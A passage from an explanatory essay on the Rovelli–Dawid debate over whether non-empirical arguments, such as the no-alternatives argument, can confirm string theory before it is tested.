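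Rovelli accepts that scientists have always relied on non-empirical arguments, as Kepler did when he trusted Copernicus's theory before it predicted the planets' positions better than Ptolemy's. But he distinguishes this preliminary appraisal, which helps scientists decide what to work on, from validation, which makes a theory reliable enough for others to depend on. He objects that the Bayesian use of "confirmation" hides the difference. Dawid agrees that no theory has ever been conclusively established without empirical tests, and doesn't expect that to change. He and Rovelli still disagree about how confident anyone should be in a theory before it has been tested.

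On Dawid's account, physicists who want to be more confident in string theory should encourage the search for rivals. In the example, a search with only a 5% chance of missing existing rivals raised the probability of T to 0.92 when it found none. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, Dawid (2020) likewise argues that his view favors pursuing alternative research programs rather than suppressing them.

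Dawid's latest restatement, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, is more cautious about the state of the field. He says that string theorists in the 1990s were too optimistic about completing the theory, and that decades of intense work have not come close to a full formulation. He still maintains that the arguments for its viability "don't look weaker today than 25 years ago." Another 25 years without a convincing rival should strengthen the no-alternatives argument a little. But the slow progress is also evidence that the problem is extremely hard, and the harder it is, the more likely physicists are to have missed any rivals that exist.
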